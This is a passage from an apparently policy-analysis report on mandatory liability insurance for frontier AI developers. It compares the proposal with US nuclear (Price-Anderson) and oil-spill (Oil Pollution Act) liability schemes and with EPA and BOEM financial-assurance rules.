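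Even crude premiums, which don't vary with a developer's precautions, could do some good by limiting how much dangerous activity takes place. The earlier model earned its developer $300 million a year and benefited nobody else. If the developer had to pay $1 billion a year to insure the whole loss, it would drop the project, which would save society $700 million a year. But the same premium could also stop a worthwhile project. If the model earned $900 million a year, then with the safety measure it would be worth $200 million a year to society, after subtracting $200 million for the measure and $500 million for the remaining harm. The developer would still drop it, because the premium would be $1 billion whatever precautions it took.

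Trout agrees that insurers sometimes hide evidence. He would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which would remove part of the motive because evidence of carelessness would matter less in court. He cites workers' compensation, which made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 while insurers' engineers inspected factories, but machinery and working methods also changed in those years, so the decline can't all be credited to insurers. Under strict liability, developers would still have a reason to hide evidence that their model caused the harm.

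Both sides want developers to report incidents and safeguards to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff also recommend mandatory tests and audits, but they admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers. Their evidence therefore weakens the case for insurance more than it strengthens the case for any particular rule.

### A single insurer for the whole industry

Trout's preferred design is meant to avoid the failures of the cyber insurance market. One specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not switch to a less demanding competitor, and the insurer could spread the cost of research and inspection across all of them. If developers would not form a mutual, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. Nuclear insurers use both arrangements and also inspect plants.

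He would ban pure captives because an insurer owned by one developer is not independent enough to restrain that developer and does nothing about problems the industry shares.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, might gain from an insurance mandate. He did the research before joining the company, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and says the company did not fund it.

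*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that each insurer gains in the short term from reducing its customers' risks, but that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. A single insurer owned by outside investors would have the same need as the group. A mutual has less reason to keep risk high, because the firms that own it pay the premiums, but it must also discipline those firms. Trout answers that no single developer would control the board, which protects against one reckless member but helps less if all the members want to move quickly.

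The size of the policy matters as much as who owns the insurer. With $20 billion of cover, the safety measure would reduce expected claims by only $10 million a year. The insurer could still make the measure a condition of cover, and a developer legally required to insure would have to comply. But the measure would cost the developer $150 million a year more than it saved on its own liability, so the developer would rather pay a $20 million surcharge to avoid the condition, and an insurer interested only in profit would accept. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid such waivers or set the minimum precautions itself, which would make the insurance mandate partly a safety rule.

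### What reduction an analyst could defend

For frequent accidents with visible causes, an analyst could cite the Michigan study for a reduction of roughly a quarter to a third when risk-based premiums replace flat ones. No study supports applying that range to AI catastrophes. Trout does not try to quantify the effects he describes, and the cyber insurance record gives no percentage either. The effect could even be negative, since a policy covering the full $1 trillion at a flat premium would remove the developer's existing $50 million incentive.

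Experts could supply a range, as the Circular allows, but the analyst should present it as their judgment. A break-even calculation would be more informative. Suppose five developers share one pool with $20 billion of capital, and investors want an extra return of 2 to 8 percent. If that return counts as a real cost, the mandate costs each developer $80 million to $320 million a year. The safety measure is worth $300 million a year after its own cost. At $80 million, the mandate breaks even if it has a 27 percent chance of getting the developer to adopt the measure, but at $320 million it loses money even if adoption is certain.

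## What the nuclear and oil-spill liability schemes show

The United States already requires two industries to show that they can pay for a disaster. Owners of nuclear power plants have had to do so since 1957, and a 1990 law sets similar requirements for oil tankers and offshore wells. Trout's capped, insured liability for AI developers follows the nuclear scheme closely. Each industry has since had a serious accident, so an agency can check how the schemes performed.

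### The layers of nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, electric utilities and their suppliers were unwilling to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry owes after an accident and is meant to ensure that money up to that limit will be available. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public and gives up most of its legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The table shows where the money comes from.

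| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, under a policy for the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective assessments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

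The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies, writes the private policies. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its policy in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The pool's website describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for each site, so claims from one accident reduce the coverage left for the next.

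If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of the covered reactors split the excess equally. They don't set this money aside beforehand. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. After the worst accident the scheme covers, victims might wait until the seventh year for the last of their money.

If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to "thoroughly review" the accident and take the action it considers necessary, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. The Act doesn't specify a source for any further money. The shortfall could be large. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation there, and if each counted as a separate accident, the combined American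 limit would be $47.8 billion.

Congress may also abandon a liability cap after a disaster. Pace and Dixon (2017), in *Assigning Responsibility Following a Catastrophe*, reviewed the schemes that Congress has substituted for ordinary lawsuits. They warn that once the public hears of families who cannot recover their losses, the pressure to change or repeal the rules may be irresistible. An AI developer therefore could not be sure that Congress would keep a $200 billion cap after a trillion-dollar loss. That doubt might make the developer more careful, but it would also make the cap less attractive to investors.

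### How the government's share shrank

At first, private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor site and the government promised another $500 million, for a total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with assessments of $5 million per reactor. By 1982 assessments on about 80 reactors came to $400 million, and private insurance, which had grown to $160 million, supplied the rest of the $560 million. Congress raised the assessments sharply in 1988.

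This history gives some support to the idea of starting AI insurance with a government backstop and withdrawing it later. However, the government could withdraw because dozens of new reactors had joined the scheme, and the number of frontier AI developers may never grow that much. The nuclear scheme also loses cover when reactors close. Thirteen closed permanently between 2013 and April 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). At the present maximum per reactor, including the surcharge, those 13 would have added about $2.2 billion of cover.

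The liability cap has lasted much longer than the government's indemnity for large reactors. Legal Planet (2016), an environmental law blog, argues that Congress meant the Act to help a young industry, not to subsidize it permanently. In 2024 Congress added 40 years to the period in which new reactors can be covered, which now runs to the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate. Anyone who proposes a temporary liability cap for AI developers should therefore explain what would make Congress end it.

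The Act requires less of small reactors' owners. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes no assessments and needs a policy of at most $74 million. The federal government pays any further damages, up to a total of $560 million. Six 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale could share one such policy. Generating capacity is a rough guide to how much radioactive material a reactor holds. A similar exemption for AI models trained with less computing power would be riskier, because a small model could still help a criminal make a pathogen.

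### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant's insurers had $140 million available. Coverage was already in place when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the insurers paid a total of about $71 million in claims and litigation costs.

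So the private insurance worked quickly in an accident that used about half of it. No accident has yet required assessments on other owners.

The reactor's owner lost much more than the insurers paid. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. The NRC now requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to stabilize and decontaminate a damaged reactor.

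The assessments by themselves give an owner very little reason to prevent an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $16.3 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. The precaution saves $1.63 million a year in expected damages, but the reactor's owner saves only about $17,000 of that on its assessment, because the insurers and the other owners would pay almost all the rest. If the accident would also destroy a $5 billion plant and cost $1 billion to clean up, avoiding those losses is worth another $600,000 a year to the owner, before counting any property insurance payout. Friedman's plan for AI avoids part of this problem, because competitors pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets.

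### The insurers and the industry's safety body

Equal assessments give owners a reason to watch one another. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares lessons from equipment failures and near misses. The utilities' mutual property insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The liability insurers also send their own engineers to inspect plants.

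Price-Anderson premiums alone could not have had much influence. Even if an excellent record halved the average site's premium, the owner would save only $750,000 a year, less than a large reactor typically earns in revenue in a day or two. INPO relied more on embarrassment, by reporting grades in front of other utilities' chief executives, and on the fear that one bad plant could get them all closed. Joseph Rees describes this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO, and stresses that the institute also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down.

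The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates his point. INPO criticized its management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors in the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests that plants were running more safely. But nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance. INPO's inspections, new NRC rules and alarm over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident all came at about the same time, and owners also earned more from reactors that ran without interruption. The industry does show that companies can police one another when they expect to share the consequences of an accident. But electric utilities in the 1980s lost little by sharing information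 because they mostly had local monopolies, whereas AI developers compete directly for the same customers.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger accidents. Economists usually measure it as the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for coverage up to the cap. No insurer sells full coverage, so they have to estimate what it would cost. If *X* is the damage in a year, *L* the liability limit and *M* the largest possible loss, the fair premium for losses above the limit is

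∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, taken from *L* to *M*.

In words, this takes each dollar of damage above the limit, finds the chance that damage will reach it, and adds up those chances.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, modeled the damage with a log-logistic distribution, for which

P(*X* > *x*) = 1 / [1 + (*x*/*a*)^*b*].

The constants *a* and *b* set the scale of the losses and how quickly large ones become rare. Dubin and Rothwell estimated the curve from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of coverage and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They concluded that the cap was worth $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when it was $560 million, and about $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised it to about $7 billion.

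In a comment on the article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that its estimates relied on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Their corrected figures were about $13 million and $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used the same definition in 2008, when the cap was about $10 billion, but took its data from studies by the NRC and the Department of Energy. It estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. One percent would be about $5.7 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time, at CBO's assumed cost of roughly $72 per megawatt-hour. CBO's estimate is therefore compatible with the corrected $2.3 million but not with the original $22 million.

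Grist reports another estimate, from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, which valued the subsidy at roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that opposes nuclear power, that office relied on Dubin and Rothwell's results, so the two estimates share the same error.

The estimates also differ because they assume different caps and because nobody has observed the accidents that matter most. The result depends heavily on how quickly the probability of an accident is assumed to fall as the damage rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of damage above $160 million is 1 in 1,000, the cap is $560 million and the largest possible loss is $100 billion. If the chance of exceeding a given amount of damage halves each time that amount doubles, expected losses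 above the cap are about $830,000 a year. If the chance falls by only 29 percent with each doubling, expected losses above the cap are $7.4 million a year, about nine times as much. Claims below $160 million would be little help in choosing between the two assumptions.

Under Circular A-4, the subsidy is mostly a transfer from potential victims and taxpayers to reactor owners and their customers. A cap's real costs come from the precautions owners skip and the plants they build only because others carry the risk. None of these studies measures either effect. The studies may also attribute to the Act relief that bankruptcy would provide anyway. A utility that could pay only $5 billion gains nothing directly from a $16.3 billion cap unless the law would otherwise require it to insure the difference.

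In the shared example, the two expert estimates used earlier would value a $200 billion cap at $80 million or $8 billion a year.

### Strict but capped liability for oil spills

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The act requires a company responsible for a spill to pay for cleanup, damage to natural resources and certain economic losses, whether or not the company was careless. The only defenses are an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of certain third parties.

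The Act caps this liability for most spills. The amounts below come from the liability and financial-responsibility sections of the U.S. Code, before regulators adjust them for inflation.

| Source of the spill | Most the company owes | Proof it must give that it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,900 per gross ton or $16 million, whichever is greater | The full amount |
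| Single-hull tanker of that size | $3,000 per gross ton or $22 million, whichever is greater | The full amount |
| Offshore oil facility | $75 million plus all cleanup costs | $35 million in federal waters and $10 million in state waters, or up to $150 million if the risk justifies it |
| Onshore facility | $350 million | None under this Act |

The cap disappears if the company's gross negligence, willful misconduct or violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. A contractor's misconduct or violation generally counts too. A company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill, refuses to cooperate with the cleanup or disobeys an official order without good cause. Safety rules strengthen liability because a company that breaks one may face unlimited damages. If Congress copied this provision for AI without also creating safety rules, victims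 would have to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct to lift the cap.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, an insurer or other guarantor never owes more than the amount it guaranteed, even when the polluter's own liability has no limit. Lifting the cap on liability therefore helps victims only if the polluter has money of its own to pay beyond that amount.

Most ships over 300 gross tons must obtain a certificate of financial responsibility before they use American waters. The owner can qualify with insurance, a bond, a guarantee, a letter of credit or its own finances. The government can turn away, detain or seize a ship that lacks this proof. Under the U.S. Code, people harmed by a spill from a ship can claim directly from its guarantor. The mutual clubs that insure most of the world's ships objected to this exposure and refused to act as guarantors, but new specialist companies took over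 the business. This is mildly encouraging for AI because it shows that a refusal by existing insurers need not be final, although the new guarantors took on a risk with a fixed limit and a long record of claims.

An owner with several ships has to prove only that it can cover the largest possible liability for any one of them. That is reasonable when two ships are unlikely to have disasters at once, but it would be less reasonable for a developer that sells several models built on the same flawed system.

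The requirements for offshore wells are weaker. Until 1996, each offshore facility had to prove it could pay $150 million, twice its damages cap. Congress then lowered the usual minimum in federal waters to $35 million. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023), which regulates offshore leasing, raised the damages cap for inflation from about $137.7 million to $167.8 million, but the statutory range for proof of ability to pay remained $35 million to $150 million. Even the highest requirement would no longer cover damages up to the cap, let alone cleanup costs, which have no limit.

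The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* describes raising the liability limits for ships and other facilities with inflation as necessary to preserve the limits' "deterrent effect". Consumer prices would be a poor index for liability limits in an AI law, because the harm a new model could do may grow much faster than prices.

Deciding which insurance policy applies can also be difficult. In February 2026 the bureau published a notice, *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Federal Oil and Gas Leases*, on how coverage depends on when an incident begins. An AI incident could begin when the developer trained a flaw into the model, released the model, or first had reason to notice the flaw.

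### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

The Act also relies on a federal fund that pays for cleanup and claims when the responsible company does not. The fund can then sue the company to recover the money, and it reimburses companies that have paid more than their cap. Its main income has been a tax on oil, most recently 9 cents a barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) notes that the tax was due to expire at the end of 2025. The tax had lapsed before, from 1995 until 2006, and the fund's balance fell to $485 million. In May 2026 the fund's main account held $8.6 billion, according to the National Pollution Funds Center (2026), the Coast Guard office that runs it.

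A careful oil company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one, so the fund compensates victims, but the tax gives companies no reason to improve. The fund's legal power to recover costs from companies provides some incentive, but only for those that still have money. Congress limited the fund's spending to $1.5 billion per incident so that a single spill could not empty it. A fund large enough for the worst spill would cost the industry more every year, even though such spills have been rare. The designers of an industry fund for AI would face the same choice between limiting payouts and charging companies more, and they would be less certain how large the worst case is.

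### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The well released more than 100 million gallons of oil.

| Amount | At the time of the spill |
|---|---|
| BP's cap on damages, with cleanup costs on top | $75 million |
| Proof of ability to pay that the Act could require | $35 million to $150 million |
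| Most the trust fund could spend on one incident | $1 billion |
| What BP and other responsible parties paid | About $67 billion (2018 dollars) |

BP paid nearly 900 times the $75 million damages cap in total, but that total includes government penalties and about $14 billion spent on the response. The Act has never capped cleanup costs for offshore wells. Damages alone still far exceeded $75 million.

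The cap had little effect on what happened. BP gave it up within months, under intense public pressure, and probably would have lost its protection anyway. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. The Oil Pollution Act also lets states impose their own liability, so the federal cap did not limit everything BP might owe.

BP could pay because it was very large and because the accident left most of its business intact. It had earned about $17 billion in 2009, and its other oil fields and refineries kept producing income. The company suspended its dividend and sold assets worth roughly $38 billion. It also had years to pay, and as part of its penalties it sends $76 million a year to the trust fund until 2031.

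A smaller operator might have met the same legal requirements with far less money. For example, a company with $2 billion in reachable assets and a $150 million policy could have paid only about 3 percent of the $67 billion. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of such a spill by 1 in 10,000 would save BP $6.7 million a year in expected payments, but would save the smaller company only about $200,000. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point more cautiously, saying that a similar spill by different parties could have different effects on the trust fund.

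The consulting firm Opportune (2026) counted 12 independent offshore producers that had filed for bankruptcy since its 2016 study, with about $8.4 billion in future costs for plugging wells and removing equipment. Reorganized companies, buyers, partners and former owners took on nearly all of these costs, leaving about $109 million with no one to pay it. This is a good record, but it covers predictable costs attached to property that other companies wanted or had once owned. No company would want to take on the debt from a huge spill.

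BP could pay for the damage, so by Shavell's argument it had nearly the full incentive to take care, yet a court found its conduct grossly negligent. The accident shows that a company able to pay for the harm it causes may still use poor judgment. It doesn't show that liability has no effect, since nobody knows how many other accidents liability prevented.

### Whether the 1990 law reduced spills

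Tanker spills became much rarer after 1990, but the largest fall came before the Oil Pollution Act passed that year. ITOPF, which advises on responses to tanker spills, counted an average of about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. The worldwide figures are an imperfect comparison for the United States, because many of the same ships visit American ports and international rules soon followed America in requiring double hulls.

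The Act changed many things besides liability. It required new tankers to have double hulls, with an outer shell that can be punctured without releasing oil, and phased out single-hull tankers by 2015. It also tightened rules for crews, required spill response plans and increased penalties.

Yip, Talley and Jin tried to isolate the effect of one of these changes in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (2011). Using Coast Guard records of accidents between 2001 and 2008, they estimated that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. If total spillage from tankers had fallen by 80 percent, from 100 to 20 (invented figures), double hulls alone could explain the drop from 100 to 38. The remaining drop from 38 to 20 would have to be divided among crew rules, better navigation, changes in traffic, penalties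 and liability, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

Liability might also have encouraged owners to buy double-hull ships sooner, but Congress did not set different caps for large single-hull and double-hull tankers until 2006, when the compulsory phase-out of single hulls was well under way. Under today's statutory amounts, a 100,000-ton tanker would have a liability cap of $300 million with a single hull and $190 million with a double hull.

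The Texas bond requirement applied to some drillers months before others, but the federal liability rules applied to every spill after 18 August 1990, leaving no American tankers under the old law for comparison. An agency can reasonably say that the 1990 package as a whole made tankers safer, but it has no sound basis for attributing a particular share of the improvement to liability or financial assurance.

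### How closely frontier AI resembles reactors and tankers

The nuclear and oil-spill schemes differ from a possible AI scheme in who could pay and how well insurers could judge the risk.

| | Nuclear power | Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares the cost | Owners of 95 reactors | Oil companies, through a tax on each barrel | A handful of developers |
| Record of losses | Many small incidents, no claims above the private policies | Many spills, few catastrophic ones | No catastrophe yet |
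| Limits on harm | Material at one site, though radiation spreads | Oil in one ship or reservoir | No clear physical limit |
| Tracing the cause | Usually easy for the release, hard for a single cancer | Usually easy for a large spill | Easy or very hard, depending on the accident |
| Safety regulator | Licenses every reactor | Inspects ships and wells | No federal licensing |

The number of participants matters most for assessments. If five developers each promised the same $158 million as a reactor owner, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, they would have to promise $3 billion each. Even $15 billion would cover only 1.5 percent of the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the shared example.

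Insurers of reactors and tankers also had better evidence about accidents that had not happened than AI insurers would have. Engineers could work out which pumps and valves would have to fail for a core to melt, and test those parts separately. Insurers could count the groundings and collisions that lead to spills. An AI developer can test a model many times, but nobody has an agreed list of the failures that would cause a catastrophe or a way to combine their probabilities.

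Even an oil spill can take work to trace. The National Pollution Funds Center tells officials to gather registrations, bills of sale and witness statements to identify a leaking vessel's owner, with as much proof as they would need for a civil penalty. If a criminal misused an open AI model, there may be no records at all. An AI scheme that copied only the trust fund could still pay the victims, but it would have nobody to recover the money from.

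Both American schemes have operated alongside safety regulators. The NRC decides whether a reactor may operate. The Coast Guard inspects tankers and can keep them out of port. In 2010 the offshore regulator was the Minerals Management Service, which also collected revenue from the companies it supervised. The government broke it up after Deepwater Horizon. The offshore case does not suggest that liability makes up for weak regulation, though this history is not enough to conclude that weak regulation caused the spill.

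A 2024 law required the NRC to license and regulate nuclear plants more efficiently, and executive orders in May 2025 went further, according to the Congressional Research Service. If much of the plants' safety is due to insurers and INPO, the safety record should stay good even if NRC oversight becomes lighter. Because accidents are so rare, it might take decades to find out whether it does.

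## How federal agencies have scored financial-assurance rules

Federal agencies have analyzed rules that make companies prove they can pay for harm. An agency considering compulsory insurance for AI developers could use these analyses to see how others treated premiums, taxpayer protection and safer conduct. The fullest examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2016 analysis for mines and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's (BOEM) 2024 rule for offshore oil platforms. Both agencies used the 3 and 7 percent discount rates of the 2003 Circular, which is in force again.

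### Cleanup costs at mines

The Superfund law of 1980, known as CERCLA, makes companies liable for cleaning up hazardous substances at their sites. If a company defaults, the government may have to pay for the cleanup. Section 108(b) allows EPA to require proof in advance that companies can pay. In January 2017 EPA proposed requiring this proof from hardrock mines, which produce metals such as copper and gold and minerals such as phosphate.

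EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis of Financial Responsibility Requirements under CERCLA § 108(b)* (2016) covers 221 mines and processing plants owned by 121 parent companies. EPA studied 49 of the sites in detail, extrapolated to the rest, and estimated that the owners would need $7.1 billion of coverage. EPA's preferred option required them to obtain all of it through insurance, bonds, letters of credit or trust funds. A second option let companies that passed a financial test self-insure. The table shows the results at a 7 percent discount rate.

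| EPA's estimate | Preferred option | With a financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Cover from insurance, bonds and similar instruments | $7.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Yearly cost to mining companies | $171 million | $111 million |
| Part of that cost counted as a transfer | $127 million | $81 million |
| Part counted as a cost to society | $44 million | $30 million |
| Cleanup costs moved off the government, total for 2021–2055 | $527 million | $511 million |

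The only costs to society that EPA counted were the fees and commissions that mining companies would pay to financial institutions, plus less than $1 million a year in paperwork. It treated the rest, the net cost of the capital behind the policies and bonds, as a transfer from the mining industry to the financial industry.

To estimate the government's savings, EPA multiplied the $7.1 billion by 7.5 percent, the rate at which mining firms close according to Census data. It called the result a high-end estimate because it assumed closed firms would pay nothing toward cleanup. But that rate is annual, and a mine's obligations can last for decades, so the share left to the government might be higher.

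Expected claims on the government of $527 million, spread evenly over 35 years, come to about $15 million a year, a small part of the $127 million that EPA called a transfer. Most of the rest would pay for capital. Part of that is probably a real cost, so EPA's cost estimate of $44 million looks too low.

EPA followed the Circular by reporting the $527 million in taxpayer relief but stating that this shift in costs was not a social benefit. A small part of the relief might still count as one. OMB's 1992 Circular A-94 estimates that raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy an extra 25 cents, which would put the benefit at roughly $4 million a year.

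EPA did not put a dollar value on the benefits that would count. It expected mines to prevent more contamination, cleanups to start sooner, and investors to learn more about companies' environmental liabilities. It discussed research on whether financial responsibility improves environmental performance, but did not estimate the improvement or what mines would spend to achieve it.

EPA's figures allow a rough break-even calculation. If the $7.1 billion represents future cleanup costs, as EPA assumed when estimating the government's burden, those costs average about $200 million a year. Ignoring discounting and the cost of extra precautions, the preferred option would break even if it reduced cleanup costs by about 22 percent. This is close to the low end of the range found for Michigan's gas stations when private insurance replaced a flat-fee fund. The comparison is loose because mines differ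 from fuel tanks, but it is more useful to a reader than a blank entry.

The choice between EPA's two options depended heavily on these missing values. The financial test would have saved society $14 million a year and left taxpayers exposed to only $16 million more in total. It was clearly cheaper on the quantified figures, yet EPA preferred the option without it. The justification for making even financially strong companies buy coverage would have to come from effects EPA did not put a dollar value on, such as inspections by insurers. The same issue would arise for AI if Alphabet could satisfy an insurance mandate by showing that its balance sheet was strong enough.

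### Why EPA issued no mining rule

EPA never adopted the proposal. According to the opinion in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler*, other federal agencies, state agencies and the industry argued that existing programs and modern mining practices made it unnecessary. EPA agreed under a new administration and announced in *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018) that it would issue no final regulations.

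CERCLA ties financial-assurance requirements to the "degree and duration of risk" from handling hazardous substances. In its 2018 notice, EPA interpreted this as the risk that taxpayers will have to fund a cleanup, and concluded that the risk from modern mines was too low to justify a rule. EPA considered existing state and federal controls on mining, including financial requirements, so much of the dispute was about what Circular A-4 calls the baseline.

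Six environmental groups sued. Amanda Goodin, a lawyer critical of the decision, said EPA had ignored "significant" contamination risks from mines, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Wasn't Required to Issue Hardrock Mining Rule* (2019). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, upheld EPA's decision in July 2019. It found the word "risk" ambiguous and EPA's reading of it as financial risk reasonable, according to Justia's summary of *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). The court also held that section 108(b) did not require EPA to issue a rule for hardrock mining. The industry site Minerals Make Life points out that the court had recognized in an earlier case brought by environmental groups that EPA could decline to issue one.

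EPA's reading of the statute fits awkwardly with Circular A-4. The agency decided whether to regulate by looking at the burden on taxpayers, which its own economic analysis had classified as a transfer. It read the statutory test to exclude harm to health and the environment, which would count under the Circular. A rule that prevented enough pollution to pass a cost-benefit test could therefore still fail the statutory test because mining companies were solvent.

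The court deferred to EPA under a doctrine that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges interpreting a new statute would now decide for themselves what "risk" means. If Congress authorized an agency to require insurance from AI developers, it could avoid this dispute by stating whether the agency should consider danger to the public, unpaid claims or both. If Congress wanted to be sure that the agency issued a rule, it would also have to write "must" instead of "may" in the statute.

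### Bonds for dismantling offshore platforms

Companies that produce oil and gas on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS), the seabed under federal control, must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. Since 2009, more than 30 bankruptcies have involved offshore companies without enough financial assurance to cover this work, according to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024). BOEM already required basic bonds and could demand more from financially weak companies, but it sometimes noticed too late that a company was in trouble.

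The 2024 rule uses simpler tests. A company must provide extra assurance unless it or a co-owner has an investment-grade credit rating, or its oil and gas reserves are worth at least three times the cost of dismantling the installations used to extract them. BOEM sets the amount to have a 70 percent chance of covering the full dismantling cost. It expected the rule to produce $6.9 billion in new assurance and gave companies three years to phase it in.

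BOEM estimated that bond premiums would cost companies $573 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate, or $559 million at 7 percent. Those premiums are about 8 percent of the new cover, compared with 2.4 percent in EPA's preferred option for mines. One likely reason is that BOEM's rule exempts financially strong companies, so only those that are expensive to insure have to buy cover. Premiums for the riskiest small companies could exceed $258 a year for each $1,000 of cover. Small businesses would pay $421 million of the $559 million.

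BOEM's accounting statement, the summary table that Circular A-4 requires, lists all of these premiums as costs. It lists transfers as zero and gives no figure for benefits, so the rule's net monetized benefit is minus $559 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The unquantified benefits include clearer regulation, lower risk to taxpayers, and possibly less environmental damage because companies would dismantle installations sooner. BOEM explained that the reduction in risk depended on each lease's circumstances and that it could not calculate a total. GAO, Congress's auditing office, noted the missing figures in its report on the rule.

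BOEM compared the rule with three alternatives, all of which varied who would have to provide assurance.

| Alternative | Who would provide extra assurance | BOEM's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Companies identified under the existing policy, which BOEM had only partly applied | Leaves taxpayers exposed |
| Stricter | Companies rated below AA-, unless a co-owner was strong | About $1 billion more a year in premiums for little extra protection |
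| Looser | Companies rated below BB-, unless a previous owner was strong | Weak companies gain a cost advantage and may take risks they would otherwise avoid |

BOEM objected to the looser alternative because it thought companies with little to lose would make investments they would reject if they had to pay for assurance. This loss of deterrence is the effect that would matter most for AI, but BOEM did not quantify it.

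### What has become of the 2024 rule

Several states and oil industry groups sued in June 2024. The court paused the case in April 2025 at both sides' request so that the Interior Department, which oversees BOEM, could reconsider the rule. Interior announced a month later that it would revise the rule, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*.

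BOEM proposed the replacement in March 2026 in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). It would lower the required credit rating to BB-, exempt companies when a previous owner of the lease meets that standard, and set assurance at an amount with a 50 percent chance of covering the cost. The proposal closely resembles the looser alternative that BOEM rejected two years earlier. BOEM accepted comments until 15 May 2026. When it published the proposal, it had not yet demanded the assurance that the 2024 rule requires.

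BOEM estimates that partially repealing the 2024 rule would reduce the financial assurance required of industry by $6.2 billion and save companies $484 million to $487 million a year. Its summary table lists these amounts as "regulatory savings" and puts no value on the protection that would be lost. The analyses of the rule and of its partial repeal both priced only the premiums, so the rule appeared to bring almost no benefit and the repeal appears to have almost no downside.

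The dispute is mainly about previous owners. Under federal law, a company that sells an offshore lease remains liable for dismantling work it became responsible for before the sale. In a joint letter published by IPAA (2026), a trade association for independent oil producers, industry groups accuse BOEM of ignoring law that already protected taxpayers from almost all of the liability. The evidence partly supports them, since other companies took on nearly all of these costs in the bankruptcies that Opportune counted. However, BOEM's proposal reports that losses from properties with no previous owner left to pay have recently risen.

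If a solvent previous owner exists, a bond mostly protects that company and not the public. The 2024 rule allows BOEM to pass money from a forfeited bond to a previous owner that does the work. Much of the rule's effect would then be a transfer from one oil company to another, but its accounting statement shows no such transfer.

Interior has merged its two offshore bureaus. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses reforms made after Deepwater Horizon.

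### The Circular's text and the agencies' choices

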